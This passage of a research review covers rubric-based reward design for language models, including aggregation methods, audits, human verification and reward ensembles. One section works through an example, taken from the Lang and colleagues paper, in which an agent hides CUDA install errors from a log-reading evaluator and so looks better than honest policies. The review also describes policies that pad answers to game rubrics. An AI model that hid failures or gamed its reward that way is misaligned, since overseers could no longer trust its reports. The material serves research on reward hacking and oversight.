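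The explanation is also less certain than the reversal. The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. For a given prompt, responses that satisfied more of these criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This is consistent with a policy that makes more errors because it makes more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a balanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear. They also did not test explicit penalties, since every weight in their training data was positive, and they ran each training configuration only once.

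The reference is itself a panel of models, which may share errors with the judges it checks. Its members matched medical and science experts reasonably well on individual criteria, but that comparison did not cover the ratings without a rubric. For those ratings, the panel also had instructions to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. These instructions may explain some of the preference for the untrained model.

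Their study also offers a warning sign of judge error that doesn't require a panel. It measures how much lower a probability the policy assigns to a rubric-guided answer without the rubric than with it. This gap narrowed while the panel's rubric score improved and stopped narrowing when that score peaked. But the measure uses the same rubric as the reward, so it can't flag problems with qualities the rubric omits.

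### Getting more from the criteria already there

A longer list of criteria may be unnecessary if the fault lies in how developers combine them. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stalled. After they removed the part of each dimension's score that was predictable from the others, the scores for both communication style and factual reliability were falling. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight on communication style, also fell steadily.

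They propose to give each dimension an equal say, in a method called Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation. It works in four steps:

1. For each response, compute a separate score for every dimension that the prompt's rubric covers.
2. Within the group of responses to that prompt, subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Average the results with equal weights.
4. Standardise the averages again, and use them as the advantages in GRPO.

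Take a rubric with 9 points for reasoning and 1 for style, and three responses:

| Response | Reasoning | Style | Ordinary advantage | Equal-weight advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | +0.99 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.38 | +1.22 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.37 | −1.22 |

Ordinary scoring favours A, which has the best reasoning and no style at all. Equal weighting favours B, which is good at both.

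Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method and averaged its test scores over the last third of training. Equal weighting raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4% to 72.5%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 40.7% to 49.7%. The gain was smallest in medicine, at 1.9 points, where the weights were already the most balanced. Step 2 was essential, because averaging the raw dimension scores instead gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 64.8%, lower than with ordinary scoring. The dimensions with the widest spread of scores dominated the raw average.

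*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and their weights but drops a random selection of criteria at each training step. It drops the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable. The idea is that a trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary raises the score only when the criterion rewarding it is included. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect, because if two criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that drops similar criteria together, and it did better.

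They measured quality with a stronger judge on benchmarks outside the training data. With Qwen3-8B, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average late-training score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best scores during training barely changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the main benefit was a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, and 21.5 without it. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was worse than dropping none. Yang, Guo and colleagues had expected dropout to cause problems once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality, which is a point in favour of broad coverage. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, equal weighting beat dropout in chat and science and roughly matched it in medicine.

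*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up weighted scores, because a response can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. After ordinary rubric training, Qwen3-4B answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

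The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol. A response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the baby's-fever criteria formed one group, a response would get no points for its advice about fluids unless its advice about urgent care was also right. More generally, the expected gain from improving on one criterion is proportional to the chance that the response meets the others in its group.

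The study tracks two scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The first measures coverage of each prompt's own criteria, and the second measures appropriateness on separate criteria that physicians agreed on. A model judge assigns both scores.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
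| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. This is good evidence that aggregation matters, and it weakens the claim that missing penalties alone explain the reversal Mahmoud and colleagues found.

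But aggregation does not fully explain the problem either. With a single group, no criterion can make up for another, and appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5. ProRubric adds some new annotation by ending each group with a "failure clause", a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points and lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

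Apart from those clauses, none of these repairs can add a criterion that nobody thought of. Equal weighting averages only the dimensions the rubric covers, dropout samples from the existing list, and grouping rearranges it. A quality with no criterion has zero weight under all three. At best, it improves as a side effect of rewarding the qualities that do have criteria.

### Finding criteria nobody wrote down

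Xia and colleagues found that a single prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions. To fill the gaps, they use a general preference model, trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer overall. Its score reflects many qualities, including some that the rubric omits. But it also reflects qualities the rubric covers, so simply adding it to the rubric score would reward those qualities twice.

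Their second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion, removes the overlap. It standardises the preference score within each group of responses, then predicts that score linearly from the rubric's dimension scores. It rescales the residual, the part this prediction does not explain, and includes it in the average as one more dimension. The method also removes overlap among the rubric's own dimensions.

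With one rubric dimension, the calculation is short. Let d be a response's standardised rubric score, p its standardised preference score, and 0.6 the correlation between them:

residual = (p − 0.6d) / √(1 − 0.6²) = (p − 0.6d) / 0.8

A padded response might have d = 1 and p = −0.5. Its residual is −1.38, so its average score is −0.19. A plainer response with d = −1 and p = 0.5 has a residual of +1.38 and an average score of +0.19. The plainer response now scores higher, although nobody wrote a criterion against padding.

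On Arena-Hard, the rubric alone gave a late-training win rate of 67.4% and the preference model alone gave 77.1%. Adding the preference score to the rubric as an extra dimension, without removing the overlap between them, gave 78.1%, and the full method gave 79.6%. Removing the overlap therefore added about 1.5 points, while most of the gain over the rubric came from the preference model. Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, which preference models are trained to predict.

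This method can reward a quality that nobody has named, but the developer cannot directly see what that quality is. The residual also contains any quirks of the preference model that the rubric does not explain, such as a bias toward certain formatting. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because they had no suitable preference models for medicine or science. The result arguably supports an outside check as much as richer annotation, since the new information came from preference data produced without the rubric's judge.

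Rezaei and colleagues look for new criteria in the policy's own responses. At each training step, their method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, such as the policy before training. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into about eight extra criteria. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that mentions only limewater turning milky. Under this rubric, one response gets no credit for the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another loses no points for a true but irrelevant remark about solubility. Comparing the two responses reveals both omissions. Training with the extra criteria improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics across several benchmarks.

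The method can thus add a criterion that the rubric's author missed, but only if some pair of responses differs on it, because the language model is instructed not to introduce criteria from its own knowledge. If the policy and the comparison model both leave out mild heart enlargement, comparing their reports will not reveal the omission.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by inventing bad responses before training starts. An attacker language model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion and still be poor. One judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and another that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric until the response loses points, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks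 only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location.

To measure rubric quality, Yang, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a rubric scored the better of two responses higher. Repairing the rubrics raised this rate from 70.1% to 77.1% on average over nine test sets. The rate was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses with no deliberate defect. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons.

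This is probably the best evidence for improving annotation before training, but it does not show that longer rubrics are better. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 as accuracy improved, so most of the gain came from better criteria. The attacker can also propose faults that the policy has never made. However, the same language model serves as the attacker, the repairer and the judge of defects, so the loop cannot catch a false claim or an important detail that this model misses.

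*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also revises criteria, but to reduce false credit. To measure false credit, Fan and Yoon took responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82% of those credits, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. Their method gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and counts only the lowest. Between training stages, it shifts weight towards criteria that the policy often fails and clarifies loose wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

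A revision must preserve the original requirement, so this step cannot add a new one. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has a similar rule for penalties. A rewrite may catch subtler forms of the same bad behaviour but must keep the original objective. However, MetaRubric also scores the whole response for some qualities outside the rubric, namely supported claims, relevance, coherence and concision.

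With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. On the hard portion of HealthBench, it raised the accuracy score from 10.6 to 13.0. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the HealthBench score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. But when Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final, clarified rubric, it scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below ordinary GRPO's 10.6. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly noise. Still, they suggest that a better-worded rubric is not enough by itself and much of the benefit came from adjusting the reward as the policy's errors changed.

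### Faults that no list can exhaust

Mahmoud and colleagues object to the whole approach because a rubric's author can list the facts that an answer should contain, but not every way in which it might be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. However many penalties the author adds, the policy may learn a fault that none of them covers.

The objection is weaker when the possible faults form a closed set. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on tasks that have no legitimate answer, each with a certificate specifying which claims are permitted and which are prohibited. On 45 selected tasks, rubrics that followed the certificates never rewarded an answer designed to exploit them, while rubrics written by language models did so at least 36% of the time. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers verified an exploit. The same rubrics, answers and scores gave 33%, 76% or 67%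 under three settings. Even so, the contrast suggests that a list can work when someone already knows what it should include.

A single general criterion can also cover faults that its author did not anticipate. "Makes no false statements", for example, applies to any false statement the judge can recognise. The developer can then increase the penalty for violations. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion, and adding more material to the response cannot restore it. But the judge receives only the response and the criterion, not the image, so an error about the image counts as a pitfall only if a criterion provides for it.

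*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection with FORK, a reward that checks whether each sentence is necessary rather than whether it contains forbidden content. FORK splits the response into pieces of about one sentence and matches them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which FORK divides equally among the sentences that address it, so repeated sentences each get less. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that a language model sets. A separate check decides whether the sentence is factually correct.

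Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. With equal emphasis on both, the reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five sentences of a ten-sentence answer pass both tests, its precision is 0.5, and with a recall of 0.8 its reward is 0.62. If the policy raises recall to 0.9 by doubling the answer's length with filler, precision drops to 0.25 and the reward to 0.39. Ordinary rubric scoring would have given the padded answer the higher score.

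Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used and judged it with the same rubric-free instructions. After ordinary rubric training, it beat the untrained model on 10.6% of medical prompts. After training with FORK, it won on 68.0%, with about the same coverage of the rubric. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. FORK also achieved higher precision than two simpler forms of richer annotation: adding general criteria for necessity and correctness, and giving more weight to absence-based criteria. The judging instructions stress concision and accuracy, which FORK also rewards, but the FORK-trained model remained ahead when Ryu and colleagues changed the instructions.

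A reward can therefore discourage unwanted content without listing it, but FORK then depends even more on the list of wanted content. A sentence that matches no criterion counts as unnecessary, even if it is true and useful. In the carbon dioxide example, an answer that mentions only the milky limewater has a precision and recall of 1 and earns the full reward. If it adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the grader matches that sentence to no criterion, precision falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.67. When the criteria omit a useful point, including it now lowers the reward, whereas previously it only went unrewarded. Mentioning an enlarged heart is penalized in much the same way when a blank label counts as "no".

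## The case for human verification

Adding criteria to a rubric helps only after someone has noticed what it lacks. Language models can find some of these gaps, but not when they overlook the missing feature themselves. Supporters of human verification conclude that people have to examine what is being evaluated directly, for example by looking at the X-ray rather than its labels, running the program rather than reading its test results, or listening to the recorded phone call rather than reading the help desk's notes.

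The evidence reviewers examine therefore matters as much as the fact that they are human. A reviewer who compares CheXbert's labels with a radiologist's report can catch a missed phrase, but has to look at the X-ray itself to find an enlarged heart that an intensive-care report never mentions. Many audits make only the first kind of check. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, annotators re-marked 450 answers without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. They disagreed with 31 verdicts, and in 22 of those cases the judge had passed a wrong answer. But the annotators used the judge's instructions and reference answers, so if those left out a quality such as readability, the annotators would have ignored it too.

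People can verify a random sample of items or the items a program flags as doubtful. They can also teach the system a feature it lacks.

### How large a random audit must be

Let f be the share of items that contain the missed feature, and d the probability that a reviewer notices it when it is there. A random audit of n items then finds at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose calcium in the aorta appears on 2% of films and no label covers it. Reviewers need to read 149 films for a 95% chance of finding a case if they always notice the calcium, and 299 if they notice it half the time. The number of films needed is about 3/(fd), where f is the fraction of films that show the feature and d is the probability that reviewers notice it when it is there.

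The formula also shows that an audit that finds nothing proves little. If reviewers find no calcium on 149 films, they can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 2% of films, but only if they never overlook it. If they overlook half the cases, the limit rises to about 4%. Some disagreement is normal even on simple items. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, five people independently labelled 600 items and all agreed on 85.5% of them.

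Having two people read each film is a poor way to discover a gap. If each reader notices calcium half the time, independently of the other, together they notice it 75% of the time. They need 199 films, which takes 398 readings, compared with 299 for a single reader. A second reading does help to estimate how much each reader overlooks.

Reviewers must check far more films to measure how often labels miss a feature than to find a single omission. A developer who counts blanks as "no" needs that measurement. To estimate the label rate, the share of true cases that are labeled, to within 10 percentage points, reviewers need up to about 96 true cases. If the feature appears in 2% of films, they would have to check up to about 4,800 films to find that many. An audit of 149 films would contain about three true cases.

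### Checking the cases a program selects

Most items in a random audit contain nothing of interest. Letting a program choose the items can reduce the number people have to review, but only if the program is less confident about items that have the missed feature. If calcium appears on 10% of the films it selects, reviewers need only 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If it appears on 0.1%, they need 2,995, and if it appears on none, no number is enough. A labeller that has no entry for calcium may be just as confident about films that show it as about films that don't.

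In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled 1,220 records of how developers adapt "skills", reusable instructions for AI agents. People then checked a random sample of 293 records and all 35 that the agent had labelled with low confidence. In the random sample, they added 136 labels that the agent had left out and removed 30. In the low-confidence set, they removed more labels than they added. Someone who checked only those 35 records would have concluded that the agent applied too many labels, when its main error on typical records was leaving labels out.

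Some rules for selecting items for human review use more than the system's uncertainty. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that gives each unchecked item a score with several parts and sends the highest scorers to people. One part is uncertainty, 1 − |2q − 1|, which is 1 when the system's estimated probability q is 0.5 and 0.1 when q is 0.95. Another is diversity, which is one minus the item's similarity to the closest item people have already checked. Diversity can lead reviewers to unusual items about which the system is confident, so it should help with omissions. But the system measures similarity on numerical representations of the items, and if those contain little information about calcium, films with and without it will be rated as similar.

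A developer can combine random and targeted checks by giving every item some known chance of review and giving doubtful items a higher chance. Counting a reviewed item that had a 1% chance as 100 items, and one that had a 50% chance as two, keeps the estimates unbiased. More simply, a team that can do 300 checks could use half of them on a purely random sample and the rest on doubtful items.

Random checks can also correct a judge's overall score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of all reports, and on a random sample people pass 8 percentage points fewer than the judge. The corrected estimate is 82%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more efficient version that lets a developer check the results at any point without invalidating them. In one simulation, all the judges failed together on about 8% of items, so comparing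 them could not reveal the error. The guarantee still held because it depends on choosing items to audit at random, not on how accurate the judges are. It also held in other runs where people checked 5%, 10% or 15% of the items, or 500 to 1,500 items. This corrects the estimate of average quality, but a reviewer who only passes or fails a report doesn't tell the developer which feature is missing.

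### What a small share of human labels can buy

Training uses far more labels than an audit does. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 human comparisons between summaries would take over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. They therefore tested whether they could use a reward model's uncertainty to choose the most useful comparisons.

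Gleave and Irving trained several reward models from one pretrained language model and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random, selected one and received its human label, until it had 4,096 labels. None of the three selection rules did significantly better than picking at random. In a separate test where the correct answers were known, the correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36, even with 42 models. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they shared a starting point. They also thought that the rule based on a single model's uncertainty favoured pairs on which people disagree, whose labels provide little information. Their models were very small by current standards, and they tested the approach only on summaries.

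*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on the same Reddit summaries and on a set of conversations with an AI assistant. Its method looks for labels that are probably wrong instead of cases that are merely uncertain. GPT-4o first chooses the better response in every pair. A reward model trained on those choices then scores both responses, and the method ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's choice. It keeps GPT-4o's choice for the pairs at the top, reverses it for those at the very bottom, and sends the pairs just above the bottom to people for labeling. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the top pairs, and repeats the cycle.

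With human labels for 6% of the conversation pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. For the conversations, 6% is about 9,700 labels. At five minutes each, that is about 20 weeks of work instead of more than six years. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels and measured how often a judge preferred them to the model before preference training:

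| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human input was essential. Accuracy on conversations reached 87.7% with it, but stayed near 75% when the same cycle ran without it, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels.

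However, no new reviewers took part. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues first reversed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels because a reward model disagreed with them. They did this to remove human errors, and models trained on the reversed labels performed better. But a reward model therefore helped define the standard by which they judged a method built on reward models. The reversals probably also removed many of the ambiguous pairs that may have caused Gleave and Irving's selection rules to fail.

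RLTHF also works least well where the automated labels are most likely to miss a feature. If GPT-4o consistently ignores a feature, the reward model learns to ignore it too, and the affected pairs can end up among the trusted ones. People check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all drawn from the trusted ones, and look only for low overall agreement. A feature that decided the right answer in 2% of trusted pairs would lower agreement by at most two percentage points.

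More recent work suggests that automated verification often saves less human effort than its accuracy implies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares two ways to estimate how often a model answers correctly. In the first, people label a sample of the answers. In the second, another model verifies the answers, and people label enough of them to calibrate the verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the verifier reduced the number of human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of verifier and model. Claude Sonnet 5 verified GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet this method needed four times as many human labels as direct labelling. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 verifying the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, saved about 31% of the labels.

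Raw accuracy is a misleading measure of a verifier. If a model is right 85% of the time, a verifier that accepts all its answers is 85% accurate but useless. Verifiers should instead be judged by J from Rad and colleagues' model, which is the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Cheaper machine verdicts still need human calibration.

The kind of human judgment also matters. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives a method for splitting a fixed budget between true labels and people's preferences among AI-generated ones. True labels can be much more useful when the AI-generated ones omit a feature. If two AI-written reports both leave out the heart, a radiologist's choice between them provides no information about it, but the radiologist's own reading of the film can.

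### Teaching a robot the feature it lacks

Reviewers who spot a missing feature still have to add it to the reward. This may take one sentence in a rubric, but it is harder for a robot that works from positions and angles. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way for people to teach such a robot the missing feature by hand.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. Its reward depends on the cup's height above the table and its angle, but not on its distance from the laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside. The robot models people as choosing corrections with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a high β means that corrections reliably raise the reward. No weighting of height and angle explains this push, so the estimate of β drops. If it falls below a set threshold, the robot infers that its reward is missing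 a feature and asks the owner to teach it that feature.

The owner then guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace. The owner doesn't have to score any position, because the order is enough. A trace of 39 positions, the average in one of their experiments, gives 741 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot adds the feature to the reward, then goes back to the original push to work out how much weight to give it.

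Teaching a real robot arm the feature it was missing produced rewards closer to the true one than a standard method that learns everything from complete demonstrations. This held for three different missing features. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to give ten traces for each feature in a simulator, and the features these people taught were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones. In a later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from scratch, one at a time. This method also usually beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices did the teaching in simulation.

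The idea could carry over to chest X-rays. If radiologists keep editing a model's draft reports in ways that leave all 14 labels unchanged, such as adding "mildly", the label set probably lacks something they care about. But a low β alone can't distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy correction, and there is no signal unless somebody objects. The user study did not test whether people would object unprompted, because the researchers told participants which features to teach. All 12 participants also had a technical background.

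### When the reviewers cannot see it either

Human reviewers can miss features too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. If people can't observe a feature, asking them to verify the output may replace one set of missed features with another. Training can then worsen the problem, because it favours whatever looks good to the evaluator.

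*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this objection mathematically. The policy observes the full state of its environment, while the evaluator observes only part of it and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator prefers runs with higher expected value under that belief. A standard training method treats these preferences as accurate, so it selects the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator, even if another policy's runs are better.

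In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11. A failed attempt at CUDA lowers the total to −4. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure lowers the total by a further r points. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

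Suppose r is 5, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. A log without CUDA then looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. That is better than the −4 of a visible failure, so hiding errors pays:

| Plan | True average value | Value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
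| Try CUDA and hide any error | 1 | 5 |

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the best policy does because the evaluator overestimates it more. Hiding errors is better for the agent than honest logging whenever the evaluator assigns a hidden failure a probability below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. With a smaller penalty of r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure for honest logging to be better.

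An evaluator's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, so the best plan is to stop after installing the driver, and the evaluator is 80% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −7. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt to install CUDA at −1, so training favours that attempt even though it will probably fail. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

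Lang and colleagues prove that when the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy selected by training must show at least one of these two failures if it is not truly optimal and the optimal policy does not look best. They assume an evaluator who calculates expected values, which they call unrealistic but optimistic because they expect real evaluators to do no better. Their experiments used simulated evaluators in tiny environments like this one.

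If developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly, they can adjust the training method to correct for what the evaluator can't see. In four small experiments in which ordinary training chose a bad policy, this correction led to the best policy three times, once by luck. The correction is limited because different rewards can produce identical feedback. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator would value each case separately.

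Lang and Forré make the idea more practical by describing beliefs as lists of features instead of complete histories. In their model, how much an evaluator values each feature is multiplied by how strongly they believe it is present, and the evaluator's score is the sum of these products. If someone praises a hand that only appears to hold the ball, the method assigns the credit to grasping rather than to the appearance of grasping. They suggest that a capable AI model could supply both the features and an estimate of what the evaluator believes, but they have not tested this.

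The same equation implies that the approach must fail if an evaluator never believes that an enlarged heart is present. The belief term is then zero in every score, so any value for mentioning the heart fits the feedback equally well. Lang and Forré's method is guaranteed to recover the right reward only if the examples are varied and the evaluator sometimes recognises each possible problem in them. People don't have to understand every case, but some cases must be clear enough for them to notice the feature.

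Defenders of human verification reply that developers can handle such cases with better tools. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who could read the agent's commands would see the one that hides errors. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing full views with partial ones that take fewer resources, or letting people question the policy about what it did. If evaluators gave each run a score and saw the commands in a random share m of runs, hiding errors would score 5 − 4m on average, and honest logging would score higher once m exceeded 37.5%. Questioning the policy could take fewer resources, but it requires a reliable way to get true answers from the policy, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

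Expert reviewers raise d, the chance of noticing a visible feature. If a specialist notices calcium in the aorta 90% of the time and a generalist 50%, the specialist needs to review 165 films and the generalist 299. The specialist is therefore the better choice for a random audit if they cost no more than about 1.8 times as much per film.

More time can have the same effect. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries but produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed time pressure, because hurried labellers had preferred copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. Fewer, slower comparisons might have worked better. But neither expertise nor time helps when the reviewer can't see the evidence. For a fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, d is zero for every reader, and only a different scan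 or a later examination can reveal it.

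## The case for reward ensembles

Human review is slow, and reviewers, like programs, can overlook features. Reward ensembles keep the scoring automatic but use several reward models or judges instead of one. Their supporters accept that every member has weaknesses, but argue that a policy gains little from exploiting one member's weakness if the others don't share it. An off-topic answer that gets top marks from one reward model may get poor marks from the others. The same reasoning seems to apply to missed features, since one labeller may catch an enlarged heart that another misses.

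The argument works only if the members make different mistakes. Most of the evidence for and against ensembles is therefore about how much the members' mistakes overlap.

### When only one member registers the feature

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble's members. The first takes the mean, and the second takes the minimum. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores, so an output gets a lower reward when its scores differ more. Some developers use the median instead.

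Suppose five members score two X-ray reports from 0 to 10. One report mentions the enlarged heart and the other leaves it out. Four members don't register the heart and give both reports a 5. The fifth does register it, and either marks the incomplete report down to 0 or marks the complete report up to 10. The table gives the combined score of the complete report first:

| Rule | Fifth member marks the incomplete report down | Fifth member marks the complete report up |
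|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 against 4 | 6 against 5 |
| Median | 5 against 5 | 5 against 5 |
| Minimum | 5 against 0 | 5 against 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 5 against 2 | 4 against 5 |

The mean is higher for the complete report in both cases, but by one point instead of five. That is enough for GRPO if the reports are otherwise equal, because it rescales the differences within each group. If the reports also differ in ways that affect the other four members' scores, those differences can easily outweigh the one due to the heart. The fifth member's score has no effect on the median. The minimum fully reflects a low score from that member but not a high one.

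The uncertainty penalty can make the complete report lose, because the fifth member's high score creates disagreement. The effect depends on the scale. If the same scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, half the variance would be 0.02 and the complete report would still lead by 0.08. Even so, cautious rules such as the minimum and the penalty rest on the assumption that an unusually high score is probably a mistake. This helps against false credit, but when most members miss a feature, the unusually high score may be the correct one.

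A developer can also merge the reward models before they score anything, by averaging their parameters (the numbers inside each network) into one model. The ensemble then takes no more compute to run than a single model. But *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) points out that a component with a fixed weight in this average does not have a fixed influence on the scores. The merged model may therefore keep, weaken or lose a feature that only one member detects. Weight averaging also needs networks with matching parameters, so it can't merge a model that processes reports with a different kind of model that processes images.

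### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences so they could measure true quality. It chose the better answer in each of many pairs, and they trained five smaller reward models on those choices. The five used identical data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

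They then used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score or penalizing uncertainty also prevented quality from falling as the number of candidate answers grew, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

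The ensembles helped less when Coste and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Taking the minimum reward or penalizing uncertainty reduced the late decline in quality, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

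These results show that ensembles can cope with random label errors and chance variation in training. They provide little evidence about how ensembles handle labels that miss a feature. The reversed labels did not consistently work against any feature, and the large model's preferences served as the ground truth, so a feature that the model ignored could not be detected as missing.

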